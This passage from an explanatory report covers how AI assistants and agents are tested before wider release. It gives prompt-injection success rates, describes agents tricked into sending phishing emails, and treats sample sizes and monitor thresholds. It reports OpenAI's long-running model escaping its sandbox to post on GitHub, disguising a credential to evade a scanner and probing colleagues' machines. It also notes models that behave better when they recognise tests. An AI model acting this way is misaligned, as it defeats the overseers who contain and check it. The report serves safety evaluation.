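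The safeguards included permissions for individual websites, confirmation before high-risk actions, better system prompts and a block on some categories of site, such as financial services. They cut the attack success rate to 11.2%. On a smaller set of four browser-specific attack types, the rate fell from 35.7% to 0%. Willison (2025), an independent critic, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". That seems fair for a general release, but Anthropic was asking for testers whose work wasn't sensitive and said it wanted the rate much closer to zero before widening access.

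Anthropic widened access to everyone on the Max plan in November 2025. By then, it was testing with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and was allowed 100 attempts in each test environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against its new model, Opus 4.5, compared with 7.6% with the old safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

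On 26 August 2026, Anthropic made the extension generally available to all paid plans and let Claude approve its own actions in the browser, with a classifier checking each one against the user's request. The pilot's safety evaluations were still relevant to this added autonomy because Anthropic had run them with the extension working autonomously.

| | August 2025 | November 2025 | August 2026 |
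|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access | 1,000 Max subscribers | All Max subscribers | All paid plans |
| Test | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 129 scenarios with stronger, human-made attacks |
| Success without extra safeguards | 23.6% | 8.0% (Opus 4.5) | 3.8% (Opus 5) |
| Success with the newest safeguards | 11.2% | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) | 0% (Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5); 0.3% (Fable 5) |

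The test changed each time, so the figures in the last row don't form a single downward trend. Anthropic retired an earlier evaluation once no attack in it succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra safeguards. According to a Japanese news report, @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供 プロンプトインジェクションをどう防ぐ？* (2026), professional testers designed the current attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic runs each scenario ten times per configuration.

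The measured success rate of attacks can depend heavily on the test. With the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time on the current test, about twelve times the 1.4% that Anthropic published that month. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic also changed the grading and the model's settings. Even so, anyone who had treated 1.4% as a fixed property of the product would have badly underestimated how often better attackers could succeed.

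Other results for Anthropic's models vary just as widely. Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in the extension succeeded less than 0.08% of the time on an internal test of known techniques. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against the same model and 2.0% against Opus 5.

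The kind of tool matters too. VentureBeat compared February 2026 results for Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding agent's perfect score is therefore no basis for letting the computer-use agent through a deployment gate.

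Developers therefore have to report the kind of tool, the number of attempts and the safeguards alongside the rate, but few do. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of agent use, while OpenAI published a single score for one kind and Google published none for Gemini.

At a security conference in early August 2026, a team from the firm Zenity misled several browser agents with hostile instructions in ordinary messages and calendar invitations, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026). The team got Claude's extension to send phishing emails without the user's knowledge. The report gives no success rates, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but it shows that the remaining failures can be serious. In its safety guide, Anthropic still tells users that the risk isn't zero and advises them to avoid sites with financial or medical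 information, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026).

These percentages are success rates per attack, so the chance that an ordinary errand goes wrong also depends on how often errands meet attacks. If one errand in 10,000 met an attack (an invented figure) and 0.3% of attacks succeeded, three errands in ten million would go wrong. But the launch itself could raise the prevalence of attacks, $q$, because a popular extension with access to people's email is a more rewarding target than a pilot with 1,000 users.

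### Errors that stay in memory

A test conversation normally starts with no memory of earlier ones, which makes failures easy to count. If an assistant misunderstands someone, the error usually ends with the chat. Once the assistant has memory that lasts between sessions, it may save the error and reuse it. An attacker may also plant a false memory that has no effect until the assistant takes on a relevant task weeks later.

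Suppose the assistant stores a wrong email address for a user's doctor and sends 12 messages there before anyone notices. All 12 errands would pass a test that starts with a fresh memory, because the assistant correctly uses the address it has in each one. The company should instead plant an error in the assistant's memory, run later tasks in the same account, and count how many the error affects. It should also measure how long it takes to find and delete the entry and anything the assistant derived from it.

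The Zenity researchers found that a malicious website could add false entries to the browsing history in all the AI browsers they tested. The agent might later summarise those entries as a true record of what the person had read.

### Why long runs need a much lower failure rate per step

The company's existing gate assumes that a person answers after every reply, so someone has a regular chance to notice a problem. An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks. If each step has the same independent chance $p$ of an unauthorised action, the chance of at least one in a run of $n$ steps is:

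$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the chance per step is 0.1%, the same invented rate as for replies in a long conversation. A run of five steps then has about a 0.5% chance of including an unauthorised action, which the company might accept. A run of 200 steps has an 18% chance. To keep the longer run at 0.5%, the company would need a chance per step of about 0.0025%:

$$p = 1-(1-0.005)^{1/200} \approx 0.000025$$

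That is one-fortieth of the original rate. If the company kept its old per-step limit because the model hadn't changed, it would let the risk per errand grow 36-fold.

This calculation helps set a first target, but a real agent's risks are not independent from one step to the next. OpenAI has published a detailed example of why.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave employees limited access to the model and monitored its behavior, then saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

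The first kind came from persistence. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain their actions, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept looking for a way around those limits. In one test, OpenAI asked it to find faster ways of training a small language model and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. But the public benchmark's instructions asked participants to post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its results on GitHub.

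The content was harmless and even useful. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen and built on it, and several later records cite it. In an evaluation that ended after ten minutes, the model would have stayed inside its sandbox.

The second kind of failure was hard to see in any single action. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential, so the model disguised the credential from the scanner. The model explained in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get round the scanner, so it wasn't hiding its purpose from the user. OpenAI concluded that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

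OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new adversarial evaluations, because it wanted tests that matched real use in both content and length.
- It trained the model further. Its models had become worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember helped them stay within their instructions for longer.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole run and looks for signs that the model is getting round a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.
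- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and more control over it.

OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and rerunning them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of these, without a good reason, the model explored other machines and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

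OpenAI then restored limited internal access. After several weeks, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often without weakening it.

This is a good example of recalibration because OpenAI changed the tests, the model and the safeguards before giving people access again. OpenAI gives less evidence for the final decision. It doesn't report the number of runs, the share of bad actions the monitor caught, or the monitor's false alarm rate. The replays came from failures OpenAI already knew about, so they couldn't show how well the monitor would catch a new kind. The last example was of low severity partly because the command happened to time out.

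### Why the whole run is the better unit

OpenAI's model shows two ways that steps depend on each other. A blocked action can make the next one riskier, because the model then looks for another route. A model that has found a weakness can also use it again, so one failure makes more failures likely.

Tasks also differ. Suppose that 90% of errands never present any temptation to break a rule, while the other 10% contain an obstacle that gives every step a 1% chance of an unauthorised action (invented figures). The average is still 0.1% per step, but the results differ from those of an agent with the same small risk everywhere:

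| | Same risk at every step | Risk concentrated in 10% of errands |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance per step | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Five-step runs with an unauthorised action | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 200-step runs with an unauthorised action | 18% | 8.7% |
| Average number of such actions in a bad 200-step run | 1.1 | 2.3 |

A five-step test can't distinguish the two agents. In longer runs, the second agent goes wrong less often but does more each time. A third agent might behave perfectly for 50 steps and then start probing its sandbox. The five-step test would find no failures, so the formula would predict none in a run of any length.

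The injection results for Opus 4.6 show the same problem. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, nearly every series of 200 attempts would include at least one success. The actual success rate for such series without safeguards was 78.6%, presumably because some scenarios resist every attempt while others fail early. Assuming independence overestimates the risk here, but it would underestimate the risk from an agent that acts more boldly after a setback.

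The safest approach is to let the agent finish realistic tasks and measure the share of complete runs that include an unauthorised action or end in an outcome nobody approved. A reviewer can then catch a harmful sequence even if every step would pass alone. Logs of individual steps still help reviewers find where a run went wrong and stop a dangerous action before it happens.

The drawback of long test runs is that testers can do fewer of them. A thousand five-step tests contain as many steps as 25 runs of 200 steps, and 25 runs are unlikely to reveal a failure that happens once in 200 runs. Testers can cover more difficult moments with the same number of steps by starting some runs just before one, much as OpenAI did with its replays. But those runs show how the agent handles such moments, not how often they arise, and they can only include moments that someone has thought of.

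### Several agents working together

Suppose the invented company later divides each errand between two agents, one that reads web pages but can't send emails and one that sends emails but never opens web pages. This is a sensible precaution, and each agent may pass its own tests. But a hostile page could lead the first agent to pass on a false summary, and the second, relying on that summary, could email private details to a stranger.

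Rules that check one action at a time have the same weakness. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which individually harmless tool calls formed harmful sequences in more than 90% of attacks. When several agents are involved, the whole sequence may not appear in any single log. Agents that run on the same model also share its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may work on all. OpenAI's agents worked together on a much larger scale when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

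The agents can belong to different companies. The Zenity researchers got the ChatGPT agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to mislead Amazon's shopping agent into changing an order. Neither company could have found this by testing its own agent alone. If the invented assistant will deal with other companies' agents, the company needs to test it against mistaken or hostile agents and trace how far one bad message spreads.

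### Matching the gate to the agent

Most agents don't need all of these tests. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, an international group of researchers, developers and officials published principles for managing the risks of agents. One principle is that the evaluation and release criteria should match the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the field it works in, and the scope of what it can do. The group also wants developers to define in advance when they will update or withdraw an agent.

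These three factors can change independently. An assistant that only reads public web pages has little scope, so the company could concentrate on injection and on whether hostile pages distort its answers. If the assistant can draft emails but a person sends them, the company also has to test for private details in the drafts. Letting it send emails unsupervised increases its autonomy, so the company should test complete runs and limit recipients. If the assistant starts handling messages about medication, the field becomes more sensitive even though the tools and autonomy stay the same. The company might then accept far fewer mistaken emails than it would for restaurant bookings.

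The principle doesn't provide any numbers, and developers can disagree about how autonomous an agent is. An assistant that asks for permission before each action may have more autonomy than it appears to, because a user who gets 200 requests during one errand may soon start approving them without reading them. The company can check whether this is happening by planting some clearly wrong actions among the requests and counting how many of them users reject. If most users approve them, the company should test and limit the assistant as if nobody were checking.

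## Setting new thresholds and sizing the tests

The invented company now has new tests for teenagers and for the assistant's tools. It still has to decide how many failures it will accept, what failure rate that allows, and how many test cases it needs to show that the assistant stays below that rate. (All figures about the company are invented.)

### From a risk budget to a threshold

The company starts with a risk budget, the largest expected number of failures of one kind that its decision-makers will accept over a given period. Its budget is 10 serious failures a week, where a serious failure is a reply that encourages a user in crisis to hurt themselves. Any company that offers a chatbot to a million people already accepts some number of bad replies. Writing the number down is unpleasant, but it lets other people object to it.

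A million adults use the assistant each week, and 0.05% of them have one high-risk conversation, which makes 500 conversations. Dividing the budget by that number gives the threshold:

$$f_{\max} = \frac{\text{risk budget}}{\text{high-risk conversations}} = \frac{10}{500} = 2\%$$

The company then admits a million teenagers, of whom 0.2% have one high-risk conversation a week. This adds 2,000 high-risk conversations to the existing 500, so the threshold falls from 2% to 10/2,500, or 0.4%. The allowed failure rate is now a fifth of what it was, although the number of users has only doubled.

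This assumes the budget stays at 10. The company could argue that twice as many users justify twice as many failures, which would give a threshold of 0.8%. A fixed budget limits total harm, while one that grows with the user base limits the average risk per user. Both are defensible, but the company should choose before it knows which one the assistant can meet.

Engineers shouldn't set the tolerance for failure alone. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) treats it as a business and legal decision that legal, compliance, product and machine-learning teams should make together before anyone picks a model. Before the tolerance is set, *CENTRY* (2026) adds a check of whether the law permits the use at all.

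For new agent powers, the calculation must also include the chance that a failure turns into harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates this chance, at a given level of automation, from the chance of the failure itself. Suppose the assistant drafts 100,000 emails a week that involve private details, and the company will accept five harmful leaks a week. If a person reads each draft and stops nine out of ten bad ones, up to 0.05% of the drafts can be bad. If the assistant sends the emails itself and every bad one does harm, the limit is 0.005%.

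### How many cases a test needs

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, because the assistant may have been lucky. If it fails in a share $p$ of high-risk conversations, it gets through one test case with probability $1-p$ and through $n$ independent cases with probability $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, the company needs enough cases that an assistant failing exactly at the threshold would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

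$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A 2% threshold requires 149 cases, and a 0.4% threshold requires 748. Dividing three by the threshold gives approximately the same numbers. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same reasoning to policies trained by reinforcement learning, where 45 runs without a failure show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence.

If the assistant does fail, the test has to be larger to support the same claim:

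| Threshold | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 0.4% | 748 | 1,185 | 1,572 |

The company has to pick one of these designs in advance. If it ran 748 cases, saw one failure and then ran 437 more cases to reach 1,185, the assistant would get two chances to pass. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.4% would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Repeated checks during a rollout raise the same problem.

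A test that allows no failures needs fewer cases, but it rejects many assistants that are good enough. An assistant that fails 0.2% of the time, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 748 cases without a failure. To pass three times out of four, an assistant would need a failure rate of about a tenth of the threshold. A test of about 4,900 cases that allows up to 12 failures passes the 0.2% assistant about 80% of the time, and still gives an assistant at the 0.4% threshold no more than a 5% chance of passing.

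All of these numbers assume independent cases. Test writers often produce variations on a few templates, and an assistant that handles one variation well will probably handle the others well too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction for this, where $m$ is the number of cases per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results:

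$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 25 cases per template and a correlation of 0.1, the company's 748 cases would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. It would need about 2,540 cases to match 748 independent ones. Kaur calls this use of the correction a rough first approximation, but it is clear enough that correlation reduces the information in the sample. A company can avoid much of that loss by writing more templates instead of more variations of each.

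Rerunning a case shows how stable the answer is, but it doesn't replace testing a new one. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of a prompt on the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs 92.5% of the time. But a majority verdict would count a prompt as safe even if it drew a harmful reply in 4 of 20 runs. Users get individual replies, so the company should count those 4 failures.

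### Fifty teenage cases in a test of a thousand

Suppose the company saves money by adding 50 teenage conversations to 950 adult ones, and sees no failures in any of them. Solving the formula for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The combined result for all 1,000 cases is misleading because teenagers make up 5% of the test but would make up 80% of the high-risk conversations after launch. The upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.3%, which looks like a pass, but the bound for the 50 teenage cases is 5.8%. If the assistant failed teenagers that often, their 2,000 high-risk conversations would produce about 116 serious failures a week, against a budget of 10.

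deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulates a similar case. A group that makes up 1% of the traffic suffers a 15% failure rate, everyone else has 2%, and the limit is 5%. A 400-case test of the whole population passes the system 85% of the time. A 1,600-case test passes it practically every time, because the larger sample measures the average more precisely and the average is fine.

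A guarantee for the small group requires a large test if testers sample ordinary traffic. deVadoss calculates that it would take 31,200 cases to include the 312 needed from that group. The invented company can avoid this by writing 748 teenage cases directly, instead of treating them as a fixed share of a general test.

### A shared budget or one for each group

The company could also divide its budget of 10 into 5 failures for adults and 5 for teenagers:

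| | Adults | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk conversations a week | 500 | 2,000 |
| Threshold with a shared budget of 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Expected failures at that threshold | 2 | 8 |
| Threshold with separate budgets of 5 | 1% | 0.25% |
| Expected failures at that threshold | 5 | 5 |
| Clean cases needed for the separate threshold | 299 | 1,197 |

A shared threshold of 0.4% treats every high-risk conversation alike, which is one idea of fairness. But since there are as many teenagers as adults, it exposes the average teenager to four times as much weekly risk as the average adult. Separate budgets for the two groups equalise the risk per person, though they require 1,496 test cases in total instead of 748.

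A shared budget also lets improvements for one group offset failures in the other. If the company eliminated failures for adults, all 10 failures could affect teenagers without exceeding the budget. Teenagers are more vulnerable and had no say in the decision, so a separate limit for them seems worth the extra testing.

Weighting failures by severity can tighten the limit further. If the company decides that a failure with a teenager is twice as bad, and still wants each group to bear half of the weighted harm, the teenage budget falls to 2.5 failures. The threshold is then 0.125% and the test needs 2,396 clean cases. The weight of two is a moral judgement that testing cannot confirm.

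### Checking test rates against real use

Even a large test can only bound the failure rate on conversations like those it contains. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result sets no upper limit on failures in real use, because they may all occur in situations the test hardly covers. Kaur also compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. An attack benchmark doesn't need to resemble ordinary traffic, but its failure rate is not a forecast for ordinary users.

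OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method for getting closer to the real rates of bad behaviour. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes the model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. An automated audit looks for new kinds of bad behaviour, and other models grade the replies for known kinds. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

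OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tools. Its forecasts of how often these behaviours occur had a median error factor of 1.5. With an error of that size, the forecast for a real rate of 10 in 100,000 would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

Some forecasts were off by much more. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. This happened 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, while the forecast was 1.7, too low by a factor of 21. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able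 to fix.

Assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model also worked surprisingly well. Deployment Simulation was more accurate than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 behaviours in GPT-5.4. It did better where forecasts matter most, with more accurate predictions for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, but before any member looked at the results.

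OpenAI also tried the method on agents. It used about 120,000 coding runs in which its employees used GPT-5.4 to simulate how GPT-5.5 would behave in GPT-5.4's place. Letting an unreleased model use live tools could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only network access, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

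### Models that recognise a test

Models are also less likely to recognise realistic conversations as tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it will with users. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. The model labelled 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and almost 100% of traditional evaluations as tests. Williams and colleagues attribute the last figure to obvious features of the evaluations' format, such as exam-style questions.

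A model may be able to recognise a test without acting on it, so the researchers also looked at the model's written reasoning. In 26.8% of test runs for scheming (the covert pursuit of its own aims), GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

A system that behaves better when it recognises test cases can badly undermine a sample-size calculation. If the invented assistant recognised half of its 748 test cases and never failed in those, only the other 374 would provide information about real use. If it had no failures in those either, the test would bound the real failure rate at 0.8%, twice the threshold. In deVadoss's simulations, a system that fails 6% of the time, against a limit of 5%, passes a 400-case test 0.2% of the time if it can't recognise test cases. If it recognises all of them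 and fails 60% less often on them, it passes 74% of the time.

deVadoss proposes drawing the test cases at random from real traffic and keeping the selection secret until the system has responded. A cryptographic commitment, published beforehand, would prevent the auditor from changing the selection later. This works only once a system has users, so it could check the adult version of the assistant now but not the teenage version.

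### Users and powers that are missing from past traffic

Deployment Simulation can't forecast how the model will behave with teenagers or on errands that use a browser and an email account, because the company has no such conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues caution that their good results don't show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. OpenAI's coding simulation worked because employees had already used similar agents with similar tools.

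Conversations from other people can still be useful. The researchers repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent traffic. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy for data that is years old, but both sets consist of general chat, and a distressed fifteen-year-old's conversations may differ from them much more than they differ from each other.

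A small pilot with real teenagers would help the company learn how often risky situations arise and what they look like, but it would be a poor way to show that failures are rare. If the company admitted 10,000 teenagers, it could expect about 20 high-risk conversations in a week. Seeing 20 would give a useful estimate of the prevalence, between roughly 0.12% and 0.31%. But if none of those 20 contained a failure, the company could conclude only that the failure rate was below 13.9%, and the pilot would need 37 weeks to collect 748 such conversations.

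A language model can simulate a distressed teenager in thousands of conversations of any length, but it only reproduces its own picture of one and will tend to repeat itself. The company can use the pilot to correct that picture. It could show real and simulated conversations to clinicians who work with teenagers and ask them to tell the two apart, much as OpenAI did with its coding runs. For the browser, the company could build imitation websites and inboxes, including hostile ones, and test the assistant on errands there before giving it access to a real account.

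### Leaving a margin

Since test rates and real rates differ, the company should aim below its threshold. For example, dividing the 0.4% threshold by OpenAI's median error of 1.5 times gives a target of about 0.27%, which raises the number of clean cases needed from 748 to 1,122.

This margin is modest. Half of OpenAI's forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and if misses were equally likely in both directions, about one forecast in four would still be too optimistic after the correction. A tenfold margin would require 7,488 clean cases. The 1.5 figure also comes from ordinary users of a chat product that OpenAI knows well, so a company with a new audience has no reason to think its own error will be as small. The company should replace this margin with one based on its own data as soon as it can compare a rate measured in testing with the rate in use.

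### New monitoring models need new thresholds

Many safeguards include a second kind of threshold, the score at which a monitoring model raises an alarm. A study of an assistant that offers unprompted help shows why it is a mistake to keep the old threshold after replacing the monitor, even if the new model scores better overall.

Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied software that listens to a conversation and may offer the wearer a short hint at a pause. A small model scores each pause between 0 and 1, and the assistant speaks if the score reaches a threshold. Only about 12% of the 28,058 pauses in the test called for a hint. The researchers trained six models for this job and found the threshold at which each would interrupt wrongly at 2% of the pauses that needed no hint:

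| Model | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Share of needed hints it catches |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.680 | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.710 | 69.8% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.725 | 69.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.355 | 65.6% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.205 | 55.0% |

The same false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 0.205 for one model and 0.725 for another. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered Gemma-3-270M's F1 by 28 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of needed hints a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A better model's scores aren't necessarily closer to real probabilities. RoBERTa-large ranked the pauses best, but its scores were the furthest off.

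A language model wrote the dialogues and labeled which pauses needed a hint, so the percentages are weak evidence about real conversations. But the reason thresholds don't transfer between models applies beyond this dataset. Training determines how a model spreads its scores, and two models can rank cases similarly while using different parts of the scale.

When the invented company replaces its monitor, it therefore has to run the new one on labelled conversations and choose a new threshold for it. Matching the old false-alarm rate isn't enough, because the new monitor may catch fewer harmful replies. Suppose the assistant writes a harmful reply in 1% of high-risk conversations. With RoBERTa-large's catch rate from the table, a harmful reply would reach the user in 0.23% of these conversations, which meets the gate's 0.4% threshold. With Gemma-3-270M's catch rate, it would happen in 0.45%,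 and the assistant would fail its gate even though both monitors have the same low false-alarm rate.

### Hard limits for catastrophes

Some harms are too rare for any practical test to detect reliably. Kaur calculates that if a harm occurs once in 100,000 trials, it takes 299,572 clean trials to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. The largest of eight well-known test suites in the same study has 2,100 trials. OpenAI doesn't expect Deployment Simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million conversations.

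Multiplying a tiny unknown rate by an enormous harm gives an unreliable number. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for weighing the costs and risks of AI systems, handles such harms separately. A company can put a price on a refund issued by mistake and weigh it against the system's usefulness. For harms such as a severe clinical error, *RADE* instead sets a cap that every system must meet, however useful it is, before anyone compares benefits.

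Their cap is still a probability, so somebody has to show that the system meets it. Where possible, limiting what the system can do is better, because engineers can inspect a limit directly. If the assistant can't make payments, the company doesn't have to show that the assistant empties a user's bank account less than once in ten million errands. It does have to check that the restriction holds even when an agent looks for a way round it. The same approach helps with unsupervised email, whose 0.005% threshold would require about 59,900 clean runs. Limiting the recipients would allow a looser threshold, because each failure would do less harm.

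Dangerous knowledge is harder to contain, because a text reply may be enough to do the damage. Developers can use capability thresholds, restrict access to vetted users or withhold the model. Skilled testers can also provide much stronger evidence than a long list of fixed questions. Kaur gives the example of a testing campaign that would get dangerous help from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign gets no dangerous help, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence against a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts. But the developer has to know how often the campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this.

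### The cost of blocking legitimate use

An assistant that refuses every message would pass all of the company's failure tests, so a gate also needs a condition on harmless requests, such as a limit on how many the assistant may refuse. For teenagers, the harmless requests should include sensitive ones, like a question about how to support a depressed friend. Gates for agents need such a condition too, because a gain in safety is illusory if it comes from refusing harmless work. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) checked for this by giving agents ordinary tasks with and without added safety rules.

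Suppose 2,000 of every million conversations with teenagers are high-risk, and the company could raise its classifier's catch rate from 90% to 95% by wrongly flagging 3% of harmless conversations instead of 1%. Per million conversations, it would catch 100 more high-risk ones and wrongly flag about 20,000 more harmless ones, or 200 for each extra catch. That is probably a good trade if a flag only adds a helpline number to the reply. If a flag ends the conversation, some teenagers will lose help they needed, and others may move to a chatbot with no safeguards.

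Counting only failures leaves out the burden of having people do the work. In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate jumps to 20%, and a monitor soon hands the work to people who fail 1% of the time. This cuts failures over the whole run from about 220 to 41. But if each task done by a person counts as a fifth of a failure, the total loss is slightly higher than if the system had carried on. This reasoning suits ordinary errors with known losses, but it would be a poor argument for leaving a self-harm safeguard switched off.

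The company should loosen a threshold when the reasons for it weaken, but not because the assistant has just missed it. If a pilot showed that only 0.1% of teenagers had a high-risk conversation each week, instead of 0.2%, there would be 1,500 such conversations in total and the threshold could rise from 0.4% to about 0.67%. Loosening should require the same quality of evidence as tightening, and the company should use the high end of the pilot's range.

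How much evidence the company asks for can also depend on how bad a delay would be. Kaur calculates the amount from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it is 100 times worse, and harm rates of 0.5% and 1% seem equally likely beforehand, the company needs 915 clean cases to decide that the rate is 0.5%. If it is 10 times worse, 458 are enough.

### The charge of false precision

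Much of this arithmetic depends on guesses, and a threshold of 0.4% can look far more scientific than the guess behind it. Once the number is in a policy, people may forget that it came from a guess. This is a serious objection, because the estimate of prevalence alone could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The company can answer part of it by working with ranges. If between 0.1% and 0.4% of teenagers have a high-risk conversation each week, the threshold lies between about 0.67% and 0.22%, and the test needs between 448 and 1,347 clean cases. That range is wide, but the old threshold of 2% is far above it, so the company can decide to tighten the threshold without knowing the exact figure. With a fixed budget of 10, the old threshold would remain right only if the teenagers had no high-risk conversations at all.

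A reviewer who calls the risk to teenagers "low" without giving numbers is still guessing at prevalence and failure rates, but nobody can check those guesses.

Published figures are often less precise than they seem because they omit what was counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on the early model Claude 2, which flagged 4 of 328 prompts for harmful replies. Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt, so readers can't work out the share of replies that were harmful, which is what matters to users. Kaur wants developers to publish the exact counts, what they counted as one trial, how closely the trials were related, and the strongest claim the result supports. In nine public documents from leading developers, only one result included both the number of failures and the number of trials.

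Sometimes the range is too wide to justify any one threshold. If the company could say only that between 0.02% and 2% of teenagers would have a high-risk conversation each week, the threshold could be anything from 1.4% to 0.05%. The company should then run a small, closely supervised pilot to narrow the range before setting the threshold for the wider launch.

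## Approving the expansion in stages

Suppose the invented assistant passes its new tests. Somebody still has to decide whether to admit teenagers and whether to connect the browser and the email account. The company can do both through a staged rollout, which widens access in steps, with conditions for moving on, holding or going back. (All figures about the company are still invented.)

### Who decides, and on what evidence

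OpenAI splits the decision among three groups. The Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on the Capabilities Report and the Safeguards Report, as OpenAI explained when it updated its framework. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. These leaders are also responsible for revenue, so much depends on how closely the committee reviews their decisions.

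OpenAI says its risk assessments can draw on outside research, market analyses, experience with other deployed models, monitoring after release and investigations of incidents, as well as test scores. It has made less progress on full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star" in September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines OpenAI published with that remark cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

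In November 2026, OpenAI also invited Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its safety work and report on it (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). For example, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Apollo will look at whether models could covertly work against their developers.

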